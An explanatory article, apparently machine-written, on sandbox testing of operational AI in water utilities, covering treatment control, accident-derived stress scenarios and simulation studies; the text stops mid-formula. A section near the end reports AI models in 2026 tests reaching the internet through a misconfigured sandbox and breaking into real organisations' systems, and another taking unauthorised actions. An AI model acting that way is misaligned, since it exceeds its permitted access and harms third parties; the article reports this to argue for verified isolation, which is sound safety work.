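# Sandbox testing of AI in water utilities before national rollout

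## How a waterworks is run, what AI does there, and what a sandbox is

Sandbox testing of artificial intelligence (AI) in water utilities means trying out software that helps run a waterworks, in a setting where its mistakes cannot harm the water supply. The software is operational AI, which recommends or sets chemical doses, pump schedules and valve positions, rather than software for billing or office work. Before a company or government installs operational AI across a country, it has to decide which tests to run first and what results would be good enough. Both decisions depend on what a waterworks does and how it can go wrong.

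### From river to tap

River water carries clay, algae, plant debris and germs from people and livestock. *How Water Treatment Works*, a public guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the usual steps a plant takes to remove them. Staff first add a coagulant, often a salt of aluminium or iron, which makes fine particles clump. Gentle stirring builds these into heavier clumps called flocs, which sink in a settling tank, and the clear water above them runs through filters of sand, gravel or charcoal. A disinfectant such as chlorine then kills the remaining germs, and a little stays in the water to protect it in the pipes. Pumps move the treated water into storage tanks and out to customers.

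| Step | What operators control | What happens if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coagulation | Coagulant dose and pH (acidity) | Particles stay loose and reach the filters; dissolved aluminium can rise |
| Settling | Flow, and so the time water spends in the tank | Flocs wash over onto the filters and clog them |
| Filtration | Flow through each filter, and when to wash it | Germs pass through along with the particles |
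| Disinfection | Disinfectant concentration and contact time | Live germs reach the tap |
| Storage | Tank level | Pressure falls, and no reserve remains for a fire or a power cut |
| Pumping | Pressure in the pipes | Low pressure lets dirty water in; surges burst mains |

The main measure of how well the first three steps are working is turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, which instruments report in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). For the common types of filter, the World Health Organization's *Water Quality and Health* (2017) sets a target of 0.3 NTU or less in 95% of each month's readings, with none above 1 NTU. People can see cloudiness only from about 4 NTU. Water can therefore have more than ten times the target turbidity and still look clear, so a plant whose turbidity meter has failed cannot rely on customers to notice the problem.

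Filters fail in short bursts. The Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* list upsets in the coagulant dose, changes in pH and surges in flow among the causes of sudden turbidity spikes, during which many more germs can get through. Even a filter in good condition works less well just after staff wash it and near the end of its run, so the same dosing error does more harm at those times. Turbidity is also only an indirect measure of safety. WHO notes that nobody has shown that germ removal is proportional to turbidity removal, and the Canadian guidelines cite studies in which good turbidity removal did not guarantee good germ removal. An AI that learns to keep turbidity low with as little coagulant as possible could meet its target and still make the water less safe.

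Disinfection depends on concentration multiplied by contact time, a product engineers write as Ct. Chlorine at 1 milligram per litre for 30 minutes gives a Ct of 30. If the flow through the contact tank doubles, the water spends only 15 minutes there, and the concentration has to double to give the same protection. A pump schedule therefore affects disinfection, even if the person or program choosing it does so based on electricity prices.

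Under the eCFR's *Subpart H—Filtration and Disinfection*, part of the US drinking-water regulations, the disinfectant in water entering the network may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. A utility that uses surface water without filtering it must also have either backup dosing equipment with its own power supply or a device that automatically shuts off the water when the disinfectant falls below that level. The shut-off is a hard limit, meaning that it holds whatever the control software commands. But where the state finds that shutting off the water would endanger health or firefighting, the utility must install the backup instead. Because shutting off the water is not always safe, a waterworks is harder to automate than a machine that can simply stop.

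Pressure is the other quantity that has to stay within bounds. Most US states require at least 20 pounds per square inch (psi), according to the US Environmental Protection Agency fact sheet *Protecting Water Quality Through Distribution System Pressure Management* (2021). When pressure drops, contaminants can enter through cracks and faulty connections. Abrupt changes also do damage, as when a valve closes too fast and sends a surge known as water hammer down the pipe. The fact sheet describes a utility serving 1.3 million people that installed pressure monitors after three breaks on the same main. The monitors recorded pressures from below zero to 323 psi, with 15 separate fluctuations a day caused by the utility's own valve operations. New valve procedures cut the peak to 160 psi. Software that moves valves could cause the same kind of surges even if each command looked reasonable.

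### The layers of control

Operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that sense and control physical equipment, handles most routine tasks, including turning some of these valves. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes how OT's layers fit together.

A sensor measures, for example, the chlorine in water leaving the plant. A local controller compares the reading with a set-point, the target value, and sends a command to a dosing pump or a valve. If the chlorine is too low, the pump speeds up, the level rises, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) sits above the local controllers and lets operators see readings from every site and send commands back. It might collect readings every 5 seconds or every 60. Operators choose the set-points, answer the alarms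 and can switch the equipment to manual.

NIST also describes nested loops, in which the output of one loop becomes the set-point of another. Operational AI often works in the upper loop, supplying a set-point that used to come from a person or a fixed formula. The local controller holds a wrong set-point as precisely as a right one, so the process can appear on screen to be running smoothly even when the set-point is wrong.

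In closed-loop control by AI, the AI's decisions go to the equipment without an operator approving each one. Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any loop that corrects itself from its own measurements, and waterworks ran such loops long before they had AI.

### Where AI enters

Forecasting models predict how much water a district will use tomorrow, or how muddy the river will be after rain. Fault-detection models look for leaks, failing sensors and worn machinery. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a system that South Korea's state water company planned to extend to 43 plants. One of the system's models analyzes the vibration of pump motors for signs of a misaligned shaft or a damaged bearing. Neither kind of model needs to send commands to equipment, but both can still cause harm indirectly. For example, a pump schedule based on a bad forecast can leave a tank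 empty.

Dosing models estimate how much coagulant or chlorine the incoming water needs. The estimate either appears on an operator's screen or goes straight to the controller as a set-point. Pump-scheduling programs choose which pumps run and when. K-water's version looks for the combination of pumps that delivers the minimum required pressure for the least energy. Any such scheme saves energy partly by running closer to the minimum pressure, which leaves less margin to absorb a burst main or a sudden rise in demand.

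Language models are the newest kind of AI in waterworks. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, produces text in answer to written requests; an AI agent can also take actions, such as running other software. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US infrastructure-security agency and its partners in six other countries, sorts AI uses by layer. It places predictive models mostly in the layers that run the plant, and language models mostly in the office networks above, where they may work on data copied out of the plant. This describes common practice, but an agent with a SCADA login could issue commands like any other user. Such systems also need a different kind of test because, as CISA notes, engineers usually build randomness into language models. The same input can produce different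 outputs, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

It is hard to tell how much of this is already in use. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey completed before ChatGPT appeared, contacted 366 large US utilities and got 49 valid answers. Twelve of the 49 had used AI in some form, and none had a fully integrated, continuously running application. More recently, Whittaker's *AI in the water sector* summarises a 2026 plan from Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, in which companies report live use of AI in network management, maintenance and customer service. The most important number for safety is how many companies let AI set a dose or start a pump, and the summary does not give it.

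### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In engineering, a sandbox is any setting in which an AI system can fail without harming the water supply, such as a computer model of a plant or a small experimental plant whose water nobody drinks. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises the testing of a product and advises on the rules, sometimes relaxing a few of them temporarily. These tests may involve live equipment and real customers, so a failure could cause harm.

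Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, distinguishes two kinds of sandbox in its *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026). Its AI technical sandbox, a 12-month pilot due to start in late autumn 2026, will test systems on representative data in an environment isolated from live operations. Its Energy Regulation Sandbox allows live trials in the market, with some flexibility in the rules. A third scheme, described in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), involves no technical testing. Companies discuss a real or hypothetical use of AI with a panel of AI and regulatory experts.

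A system can go through one kind of sandbox without the other. A supplier might run a dosing program through ten thousand simulated storms and never speak to a regulator, while a company could take an idea to the Reg Lab before anyone has written the software. Neither route amounts to permission. Ofgem says that taking part in the technical sandbox does not mean that a system complies with the rules or is fit to deploy, and it attaches a similar disclaimer to the Reg Lab. For water in England and Wales, Ofwat's plan lists AI sandboxes only as something to explore. When a supplier says its product has "been through a sandbox", it is therefore worth asking which kind, and what happened there.

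### The usual order of testing

Testing normally moves from settings where failure is harmless to settings where it could do serious harm. CISA's outline starts with purpose-built test infrastructure, moves to more realistic systems that are not in service, and only then to the working plant. For a waterworks, this sequence has six stages, each of which adds its own risk.

1. **Simulation.** The AI controls a computer model, and the only risk is false confidence if the model behaves differently from the real plant.
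2. **Physical test plant.** Real pumps, chemicals and sensors bring a risk of damaged equipment or an injured technician, but no customer drinks the water.
3. **Shadow mode.** The AI receives live data while its decisions go only into a log, so the added risk lies in the data connection, which could disturb the control network or give an intruder a way in.
4. **Advisory mode.** The AI recommends and an operator decides, which creates the risk that a busy or trusting operator accepts bad advice.
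5. **Closed-loop control at one site.** A wrong command can now reach the equipment before anyone has looked at it, and that plant's customers bear the consequences.
6. **Many sites.** The same fault can now strike a large number of plants together.

Shadow mode is the last stage of the sandbox, because from advisory mode onwards a mistake can affect the water. In shadow mode the plant responds only to the operator's doses, so the log records what the AI would have done but not what would have happened as a result. If the AI would have cut the coagulant by a fifth on a stormy night, engineers can only estimate what the filters would have let through. Simulators and test plants can respond to the AI's doses, which is one reason not to skip them.

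### Why a whole country is different from one plant

Success at one waterworks is limited evidence that an AI model will work at another. According to the CDC, water from rivers and lakes usually needs more treatment than groundwater, and plants with similar sources can still differ in design. Direct filtration plants, for example, have no settling tank and send the stirred water straight to the filters. Under the Canadian guidelines, such plants typically suit source water below 15 NTU. If a dosing model performed well at a plant with a settling tank, the tank was catching some of its errors. At a direct filtration plant, the filters would have to handle them.

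Equipment and staffing also vary. CISA warns that many industrial sites rely on older devices without standard data formats, and the US survey describes each AI installation as custom to its utility. Small plants often start at a disadvantage. In US data from the 1990s, cited in the Canadian guidelines, about 78% of systems serving more than 10,000 people met a 0.3 NTU turbidity limit, compared with about 46% of smaller ones. Both groups have probably improved since then, but the figures suggest that a trial at a large, well-staffed plant is a poor guide to the places where a rollout would be hardest.

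Shared software can also cause common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many plants fail at the same time. Suppose that 40 plants each have a 1% chance of a serious dosing fault in a given month. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more plants fail in a month is less than one in a hundred billion. If all 40 run the same program and the fault is in it, the chance that they all fail together is 1%. The average is 0.4 failures a month in both cases, so a test report that gives only the average doesn't show whether to expect isolated faults or a national emergency. Water companies can cope with scattered failures by borrowing engineers, tankers and spare supply from their neighbours, but this doesn't help much when the neighbours have the same fault.

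*AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a project by the research institute RAND Europe and the UK's AI Security Institute, is studying this sort of fragility in energy and water. Its concerns include dependence on a few suppliers, staff who lose their skills, and failures that spread between connected systems. RAND Europe also reports that information about where infrastructure operators use AI is limited, so a government may not know how many plants share a program until the program fails.

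Installing identical software at every plant makes it easier to apply evidence from one plant to another, but it also makes a simultaneous failure more likely. Tailoring the software to each plant reduces that shared risk somewhat, but each version then needs a new round of tests.

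## What accident reports say a test must include

Each round of tests needs stress scenarios, which are defined abnormal conditions such as a storm, a faulty sensor or a power cut. Accident inquiries are a good source of these because investigators reconstruct what the instruments showed, what the staff did and how long the public went on drinking the water. Nothing in the accounts below suggests that AI played a part in these water accidents, but an AI controller would have faced the same rivers, valves and sensors.

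### Coagulation failure: Milwaukee, 1993

Milwaukee's two water treatment plants draw from Lake Michigan. In September 1992 they switched their coagulant from alum to polyaluminium chloride because the city worried that alum made the water acidic enough to dissolve lead and copper from old pipes. The following spring, rapid snowmelt and record rain made storm sewers overflow, and unusual winds probably helped push the dirty water towards the southern plant's intake.

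Jeffrey Davis and two fellow investigators give the turbidity readings from Milwaukee's southern water plant in the National Academies' *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks*. The plant's treated water had not exceeded 0.4 NTU in ten years. On 28 and 30 March 1993 it reached 1.7 NTU, even though staff had adjusted the coagulant dose. Turbidity had fallen markedly by 1 April, but the next day the plant went back to alum as its coagulant, and on 5 April turbidity rose to 1.5 NTU. The mayor told residents to boil their water on the evening of 7 April. By then *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that resists chlorine, had been getting through the filters for about two weeks. Mac Kenzie and colleagues estimated in *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994) that 403,000 people fell ill. Investigators later attributed 69 deaths to the outbreak, most of them among people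 with AIDS or HIV.

The plant's staff measured turbidity every eight hours, the minimum the rules required, and had little experience with the new coagulant. Marsh (2023) adds in *Public Water Supply Contamination* that the lake water was changing quickly, which made the right dose even harder to find. A dosing model trained on data from the alum years would have had the same problem. Measurements of the untreated water might not have helped much either, since Davis and colleagues found no correlation between the treated water's turbidity and the untreated water's turbidity or temperature.

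The test should therefore combine a storm with a coagulant that is missing from the training data. The AI should detect that changing the dose isn't bringing turbidity down, alert the operator and recommend taking the plant out of service. Milwaukee could have safely shut its southern plant, because the northern plant had enough capacity to supply the whole area. The score should depend on how much poorly filtered water reaches customers before the plant stops. Ice made from the southern plant's water on 25 March, three days before the first 1.7 NTU peak, already contained the parasite, so an AI that waits for the peak before recommending a shutdown should fail the test.

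A simulator also has to include how water is routed through the plant. To save on chemicals, Milwaukee returned the dirty water from filter washing to the inlet, which concentrated whatever the filters had caught. A model in which water passes through the plant only once would not reproduce this buildup. After the outbreak, the city put continuous turbidity monitors on all its filters, with alarms and automatic shutdown.

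Coagulation can also fail in good weather. In November 2025 unstable coagulation at South East Water's Pembury works in Kent led to repeated shutdowns, and up to 60,170 people faced a loss of supply and a boil-water notice. The Drinking Water Inspectorate, which regulates drinking-water quality in England, found no deterioration in the raw water. It blamed poor real-time monitoring, neglected filters and too few jar tests, in which staff try doses on small samples. A test set of storms alone would leave out this kind of failure, where readings from the source give no warning.

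### Lost disinfection: Walkerton, 2000

Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 4,800 people, took its water from three wells. One of them, Well 5, was shallow and near a farm. Between 8 and 12 May 2000, 134 millimetres of rain fell, 70 of them on the last day, and bacteria from manure entered the well. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. O'Connor (2002) concluded in the *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* that the contamination had very likely overwhelmed the chlorine.

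Staff at the water utility in Walkerton, Ontario, had to measure the remaining chlorine every day, but for more than 20 years they made the figure up on most days. They logged 0.75 milligrams per litre on 13, 14 and 15 May 2000, although O'Connor's inquiry found that a real measurement on 13 May would almost certainly have shown no chlorine. He concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak, and that real daily measurements would very likely have made it much smaller.

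One test is therefore a surge of contamination that uses up the chlorine while the dosing pump runs normally. An AI that tracks only the dose would miss the problem. It needs to measure the chlorine remaining in the water and shut off the well when that level falls.

Staff also falsified the chlorine log, typically entering either 0.5 or 0.75 for every day of the month, according to Steve and Elizabeth Hrudey's account in the National Academies volume. A model trained on those records would learn that the chlorine level hardly changes, whatever the weather. Engineers should compare historical logs with independent laboratory results before training on them. They should also freeze the chlorine reading at a normal value during a test to see whether the AI flags the unchanging value.

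Walkerton's obvious backup, Well 7, was also unsafe. It could supply more than the whole town needed, but it had no working chlorinator, and the manager ran it anyway from 15 to 19 May. O'Connor found that this did not cause the outbreak, but an AI that responded to trouble at Well 5 by switching to Well 7 would have sent untreated water into the pipes. A good scenario tests whether the AI confirms that a backup is working before relying on it.

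Some works still lack the monitors that Walkerton needed. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Enforcement, transformation and recommendations*, which covers 2025, records 39 Thames Water works without adequate chlorine monitoring after the contact tank. Until a works has those instruments, an AI there can't pass a test that depends on them.

### Chemical overdoses: Spencer and Oxford, Massachusetts

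On 25 April 2007, residents of Spencer, Massachusetts, suffered burns and rashes after showering in water that contained too much sodium hydroxide (lye), which plants add to make water less corrosive. UPI (2007) reported at least 93 people in hospital. CBS News' *Lye In Water Blamed For Burns, Rashes* quotes officials who blamed a malfunction at the plant. But Jones (2007), in *Silent Attack*, reported that investigators concluded a week later that two workers had forgotten to switch the feed from manual back to automatic. Only a short extract of that account survives, on a blog, so the cause remains somewhat uncertain. If it is right, the accident suggests a test in which the pump stays in manual while the AI keeps sending dosing commands that have no effect.

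A better-documented equipment failure happened in nearby Oxford in June 2021. WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* (2022) describes how a faulty valve let about eight gallons (30 litres) of undiluted potassium hydroxide into a pipe. The pH of the town's water, normally 7 to 7.5, rose to 10 in parts of the system and 11 at one location. Because pH is logarithmic, a rise from 7.5 to 11 means roughly 3,000 times as much hydroxide in the water. The plant's pH probe should have set off an alarm and stopped the pumps, but it failed to detect the change. Aquarion found out when a customer complained of "slippery" shower water and a rash.

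In Oxford the alarm and the shutdown both depended on one probe, so both failed when it broke. An AI reading that probe would have had no reason to act. To reproduce the accident, testers should release chemical that no controller has ordered while holding the pH reading at 7.3. The AI could still detect that the chemical tank is emptying too fast, or that a second probe further down the pipe gives a different reading. If the plant has neither a tank-level sensor nor a second probe, the test has exposed a gap in the plant's equipment that better software won't fix. The state also ordered Aquarion to log every alarm test, and that log is worth requesting before any AI trial.

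### A dangerous set-point: Oldsmar, 2021

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw someone use remote access to raise the sodium hydroxide set-point from 100 parts per million to 11,000. The operator immediately changed it back. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, in *21-015 Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021), called it an unlawful intrusion lasting three to five minutes. Officials said at the time that other safety systems would have prevented real harm.

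Later reports cast doubt on the claim that a hacker was responsible. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reports that Oldsmar's former city manager called the affair a "non-event" and thought the employee praised for catching the change had probably caused it. An information-sharing centre for water utilities had earlier suggested a typing error. Someone who meant to change 100 to 110 but left the two old zeros at the end would have entered 11,000.

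Who was responsible matters little for test design, because the control system accepted a value 110 times the normal one. Software could make the same mistake by confusing units or misplacing a decimal point. Testers should send 11,000 through every available route, including the operator's screen, remote access and the AI's connection, and check that the local controller rejects it each time. Researchers also stage attacks of this kind on small physical test plants.

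Smaller errors are harder to catch. A set-point of 150 might fall within any limit loose enough for normal operation, so the test should include wrong values that look reasonable and a series of small increases that add up to a large one. Because the Oldsmar operator just happened to be watching the screen, a test of closed-loop control should assume that nobody is.

### Failed monitors and controls: England, 2025

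Thames Water's Ashford Common works helps supply more than 4.2 million people. In July 2025, a fault caused unstable and excessive ozone dosing there during parts of five days. Ozone turns bromide, a natural salt, into bromate, and one sample contained 56.9 micrograms of bromate per litre when the legal limit is 10. The level stayed below short-term health guidance values. According to the Drinking Water Inspectorate, contractors dealt with a valve problem, but an electronic control then failed and operators did not notice promptly. The online instruments for detecting unstable dosing were out of service, no effective alarm sounded, and staff had not consistently done the daily manual checks.

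This accident suggests that testers should introduce a second fault just after the first one clears, when people and software might both treat the problem as over. It also shows why testers should remove instruments completely. Some software fills gaps in its data with the last good reading, which at Ashford Common would have made the ozone look normal for days. The AI should instead report that it is missing data on the process and hand control to the fallback.

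At South West Water's Dousland works in April 2025, a control failure closed the raw-water inlet and stopped all chemical dosing, including chlorine. Water already inside kept moving through the filters and tanks and into the distribution system. An AI that set doses in proportion to incoming flow would have calculated a dose of zero, which would have been wrong because water was still leaving the plant. The correct response was to close the outlet, or to keep dosing until the flow stopped. The company has since reset the valves so that a shutdown stops water from moving forward.

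Restarting a plant carries its own risks. After a control fault at the Wear Valley works in March 2025, changes in flow stirred up old deposits in the pipes, and air in the water disturbed the online instruments. Staff saw odd turbidity and iron readings but were slow to take samples by hand. In that situation, an AI should request a hand sample before accepting or rejecting the reading.

Faults also occur together. In January 2025 a storm flooded South East Water's Tonbridge works and shut it down. The next day the power failed at the Cramptons Road works, the standby generator did not start, and a valve stayed open, letting untreated borehole water into the contact tank. About 74,860 people lost their supply or had low pressure. Testing the storm and the power cut separately would have missed that each works needed the other, which made the incident so serious.

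Even hard limits need checking, because staff can switch them off. In an audit of the Ormesby works, the Drinking Water Inspectorate found no formal policy on who could override critical alarms and shutdowns. A test that relies on an automatic shutdown should start by confirming that the shutdown is enabled.

### Checking that the sandbox is closed

These scenarios provoke dangerous commands, so the commands must not be able to reach a working plant. In 2026, several tests of AI models were not isolated in this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) how testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and initially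 found three such incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the error was in a test environment run by an outside company.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so watching a few hundred runs would probably have revealed none of them. Engineers have to test the barrier between the sandbox and the live plant directly. Before the AI starts, they should use its account to try to reach live controllers, confirm that every attempt fails, and repeat the check whenever anyone changes the network. The check is especially important if they built the sandbox from a copy of a plant's SCADA configuration, since the copy may still contain the addresses of real pumps. Someone other than the supplier should run it.

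Anthropic also mentions a separate incident, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and it took unauthorised actions. The nearest equivalent in a waterworks is shadow mode, which needs a live connection to the plant. Testers should confirm that this connection carries readings out and no commands in.

### From accidents to scenarios

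Accident reports can't show how often such events occur. The Inspectorate received 586 notifications of water-quality events in England in 2025, but that figure doesn't include faults that staff corrected before they became notifiable. Without a count of those faults, nobody can work out how often a stuck valve or a dead probe leads to harm.

The reports also can't show how an AI would have acted, or what would have happened next. Milwaukee's turbidity readings, like those collected in shadow mode, reflect only the doses its staff chose. Accidents at conventional plants also can't reveal failures that only AI would introduce, such as a model that learns to use less coagulant even when that removes fewer germs. A system that passes every test in the table has therefore met only a minimum standard.

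The inquiries did not write tests for AI, so the last two columns are inferences from what went wrong.

| Event | What the AI would see | Correct response | Measure of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm with an unfamiliar coagulant (Milwaukee) | Turbidity stays high after dose changes | Alert staff; recommend shutdown if another plant can cover | Volume of poorly filtered water supplied |
| Coagulation fails in calm weather (Pembury) | Normal raw water, rising treated turbidity | Request jar tests early; protect stored water | Time to alert; lowest reservoir level |
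| Contamination uses up chlorine (Walkerton) | Normal dose, falling chlorine after treatment | Stop the well; check the backup before using it | Volume of under-disinfected water supplied |
| False or frozen reading (Walkerton) | A normal value that never changes | Flag the reading; request a hand measurement | Time until the AI flags it |
| Valve leaks chemical and pH probe fails (Oxford) | Normal pH, but the chemical tank empties too fast | Stop the pumps; alert staff | Highest pH reaching customers |
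| Pump left in manual (Spencer) | Doses that have no effect | Report loss of control; stop issuing doses | Time until staff know |
| Extreme set-point (Oldsmar) | A target 110 times normal | Local controller refuses it; AI raises an alarm | Any change in pump speed |
| Ozone fault with monitors out of service (Ashford Common) | Missing or outdated data | Declare the process unobservable; go to fallback | Hours of control without valid data |
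| Dosing stops while water flows on (Dousland) | No inflow, but tank levels still falling | Close the outlet or maintain chlorine | Volume of undosed water supplied |
| Restart with air in the instruments (Wear Valley) | Erratic turbidity and iron readings | Request a hand sample; hold flow steady | Time to sample; size of flow changes |
| Storm, then power cut (Sevenoaks) | One works offline, then lost signals from another | Isolate untreated water; ration storage | Untreated water admitted; people without supply |
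| Sandbox connected to a live network (2026 AI tests) | Possibly nothing unusual | Barrier blocks every command; staff stop the test | Any command that reaches live equipment |

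## Simulation studies

Engineers can try most of the scenarios in that table on a computer before they risk any equipment. Waterworks use two main kinds of simulator. Hydraulic models calculate flows and pressures in pipes, and treatment models calculate what happens to the particles and chemicals in the water. Both leave things out, which limits the scenarios they can test.

### Hydraulic network models

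The standard program for pipe networks is EPANET, from the US Environmental Protection Agency. It represents a network as junctions connected by pipes, together with pumps, valves and tanks. Two rules then determine the flows. At every junction, the water arriving must equal the water leaving plus whatever customers take there. Along every pipe, friction uses up pressure, and the loss grows with the flow. Engineers express pressure as head, the height of water it could support, and a common formula for the head lost in a pipe is

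h = r × q^1.852

where q is the flow and r is a resistance that depends on the pipe's length, width and roughness. Doubling the flow multiplies the loss by about 3.6. The program finds the flows and pressures that satisfy both rules everywhere at once, updates the level in each tank, and moves on to the next time step.

Mauery, Busse and Kovalenko (2024) simplify further in *Model-Based Control of Water Treatment with Pumped Water Storage*. In their small simulator of a drinking-water plant, pressure loss is proportional to flow, so doubling the flow only doubles the loss. This keeps the equations easy to solve for a controller that replans every five minutes. But if engineers fit such a model to ordinary flows, it will underestimate the pressure drop when a burst main or a fire hydrant draws far more water than usual.

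EPANET treats the flow in each time step as steady, so it doesn't calculate water hammer, and a valve schedule that would break a main can look harmless. Its traditional setting also assumes customers get all the water they want whatever the pressure, so a pump failure appears as impossible negative pressures, when in reality taps would run dry. Newer versions can reduce the supply as pressure falls, and any test of a power cut should use that setting.

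### A stuck level sensor

Tank levels make a good first test because the arithmetic is simple. The hourly change in level is inflow minus outflow, divided by the tank's area. A 500 m² tank that receives 300 m³ an hour and supplies 360 m³ loses 60 m³ an hour, so its level falls by 0.12 m an hour. If the level sensor sticks at 3.0 m and the utility wants to keep at least 1.2 m in reserve, the true level reaches that minimum after (3.0 − 1.2)/0.12 = 15 hours. If demand rises to 500 m³ an hour, the level falls by 0.4 m an hour and reaches the minimum in 4.5 hours.

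| Hours after the sensor sticks | Sensor reading | True level, demand 360 m³/h | True level, demand 500 m³/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 m | 3.00 m | 3.00 m |
| 1 | 3.0 m | 2.88 m | 2.60 m |
| 2.5 | 3.0 m | 2.70 m | 2.00 m |
| 4.5 | 3.0 m | 2.46 m | 1.20 m (minimum) |
| 15 | 3.0 m | 1.20 m (minimum) | Empty since hour 7.5 |

Customers are unlikely to notice in time. If the tank feeds the town by gravity, losing 1.8 m of water lowers their pressure by only about 2.6 psi.

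The AI could still find the fault by comparing the sensor's reading with the level calculated from the flow meters. If it raised an alarm when the two differed by 0.3 m, it would do so after 2.5 hours at the lower demand and after 45 minutes at the higher one. A smaller threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. If the outflow meter reads 2% too high, the calculated level drifts by about 0.014 m an hour, and the 0.3 m alarm goes off after 21 hours even though the sensor is working. Tests therefore also need runs with working sensors to count the false alarms.

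The simulator also shows how the AI responds to the false reading. If the reading shows plenty of water in the tank, the AI might cut the inflow to 200 m³ an hour to save electricity. At the lower demand, the level would fall by 0.32 m an hour and reach the minimum in 5.6 hours instead of 15. Neither replayed plant data nor a shadow-mode log would show this faster fall.

For each run, the log should show the true level beside the sensor reading, the time of the first warning, every pump command, the lowest true level and the hours spent below 1.2 m. The warning time matters because the pumps may not be able to catch up. If demand is 500 m³ an hour and the pumps can deliver at most 450, the level falls by 0.1 m an hour. A warning at 2.7 m leaves staff 15 hours to find more water or reduce demand before the level reaches 1.2 m, while a warning at 1.6 m leaves them four.

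### Language models on simulated networks

Two recent studies used language models on EPANET networks. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a smaller learned controller. The language model, ChatGPT-4o by default, reads descriptions of local events and rates the expected water demand for the next 2, 4 or 6 hours on a five-level scale. The controller combines that forecast with current pressures, flows and tank levels to set pump speeds and valve positions. Wen and colleagues did not let the language model control the equipment directly because it can be slow and can propose physically impossible actions.

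The WaterAdmin study trained its controller in EPANET by shifting the controller's parameters slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, running the simulation each time, and moving the parameters towards the better result. The test network was NET3, an EPANET example with 92 demand nodes, three tanks and two sources. The target pressure was 60 psi, and anything below 20 or above 100 psi at the 13 assessed locations counted as a violation. The study compared WaterAdmin with EPANET's built-in rules and with a learned controller that had no language model.

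| Controller | Pressure error | Above 100 psi | Below 20 psi | Energy (MWh per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rules | 5.55 | 93.49% | 3.09% | 30.01 |
| Learned controller alone | 0.38 | 19.56% | 17.73% | 2.96 |
| WaterAdmin, 2-hour forecast | 0.33 | 12.99% | 20.46% | 2.03 |
| WaterAdmin, 4-hour forecast | 0.33 | 10.64% | 19.13% | 1.31 |
| WaterAdmin, 6-hour forecast | 0.24 | 7.57% | 14.95% | 0.85 |

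The 6-hour version performed clearly best on average pressure error and energy use. But with it, pressure fell below 20 psi, the minimum in most US states, nearly five times as often as under the built-in rules. The two versions with shorter forecasts had more low-pressure violations than even the learned controller alone. A utility that chose its system using only the first and last columns would unknowingly accept more frequent low pressure.

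The energy saving is also hard to interpret. The built-in rules used 35 times as much energy as the best version of WaterAdmin and broke the upper pressure limit 93% of the time, which suggests that nobody had tuned them for these limits. Well-tuned rules would have been a fairer baseline.

The main experiments varied demand but included no burst pipes, failed sensors or power cuts. The language model also used known demand levels to write the example events that guided its forecasts. A real town's notices are probably less informative. One useful stress test would be a false notice, such as one announcing a football match that never takes place or giving the wrong date for a festival. The language model can't command pumps directly, but a bad forecast can still lead the controller to run the wrong ones.

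The second study comes from Jordan, where about half the water that utilities produce goes to leaks, theft and metering errors. Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation*, used a model of a district in Amman with 1,164 junctions and 1,310 pipes. They ran it once under normal conditions and once with a simulated burst of 30.1 litres a second, a fifth of the district's demand. Average pressure was 40.2 m of head in both runs because two large reservoirs made up the loss, so an alarm based on average pressure would have missed the burst.

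Flow changes of more than 1 litre a second in fifteen pipes clustered around the burst revealed it. Ordinary code compared the flows, and a small language model running on a local computer turned the results into a report for staff. The whole process took less than two minutes. The report recommended isolating the affected zone, but the researchers didn't simulate that step, although EPANET could have shown which customers would lose water.

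By the junction rule, an extra 30.1 litres a second must reach the burst through the pipes that meet there, but the largest increase in any pipe was 2.3 litres a second. Flow that reversed or fell in neighbouring pipes could account for the rest, but Fasha and colleagues don't report any such changes.

The comparison was also easier than it would be in a working network. The burst was the only difference between the two runs, whereas real demand changes constantly and few pipes have meters. Amman's supply typically runs on cycles of 24 to 48 hours, but the simulation didn't include start-up or shutdown. One burst and one normal run are too few to calculate how many leaks the method would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. The study shows that the software components work together, but it doesn't test AI control because it had no live data and sent no commands.

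### Limiting how much worse a learned controller can be

WaterAdmin's training penalised low pressure but didn't forbid it. Two of the same researchers had earlier worked on a method with a firmer limit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, pair a learned pump controller with a trusted one, such as a simple rule that a building has used for years. At every time step, the combined system must satisfy

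risk so far ≤ (1 + λ) × the trusted controller's risk so far

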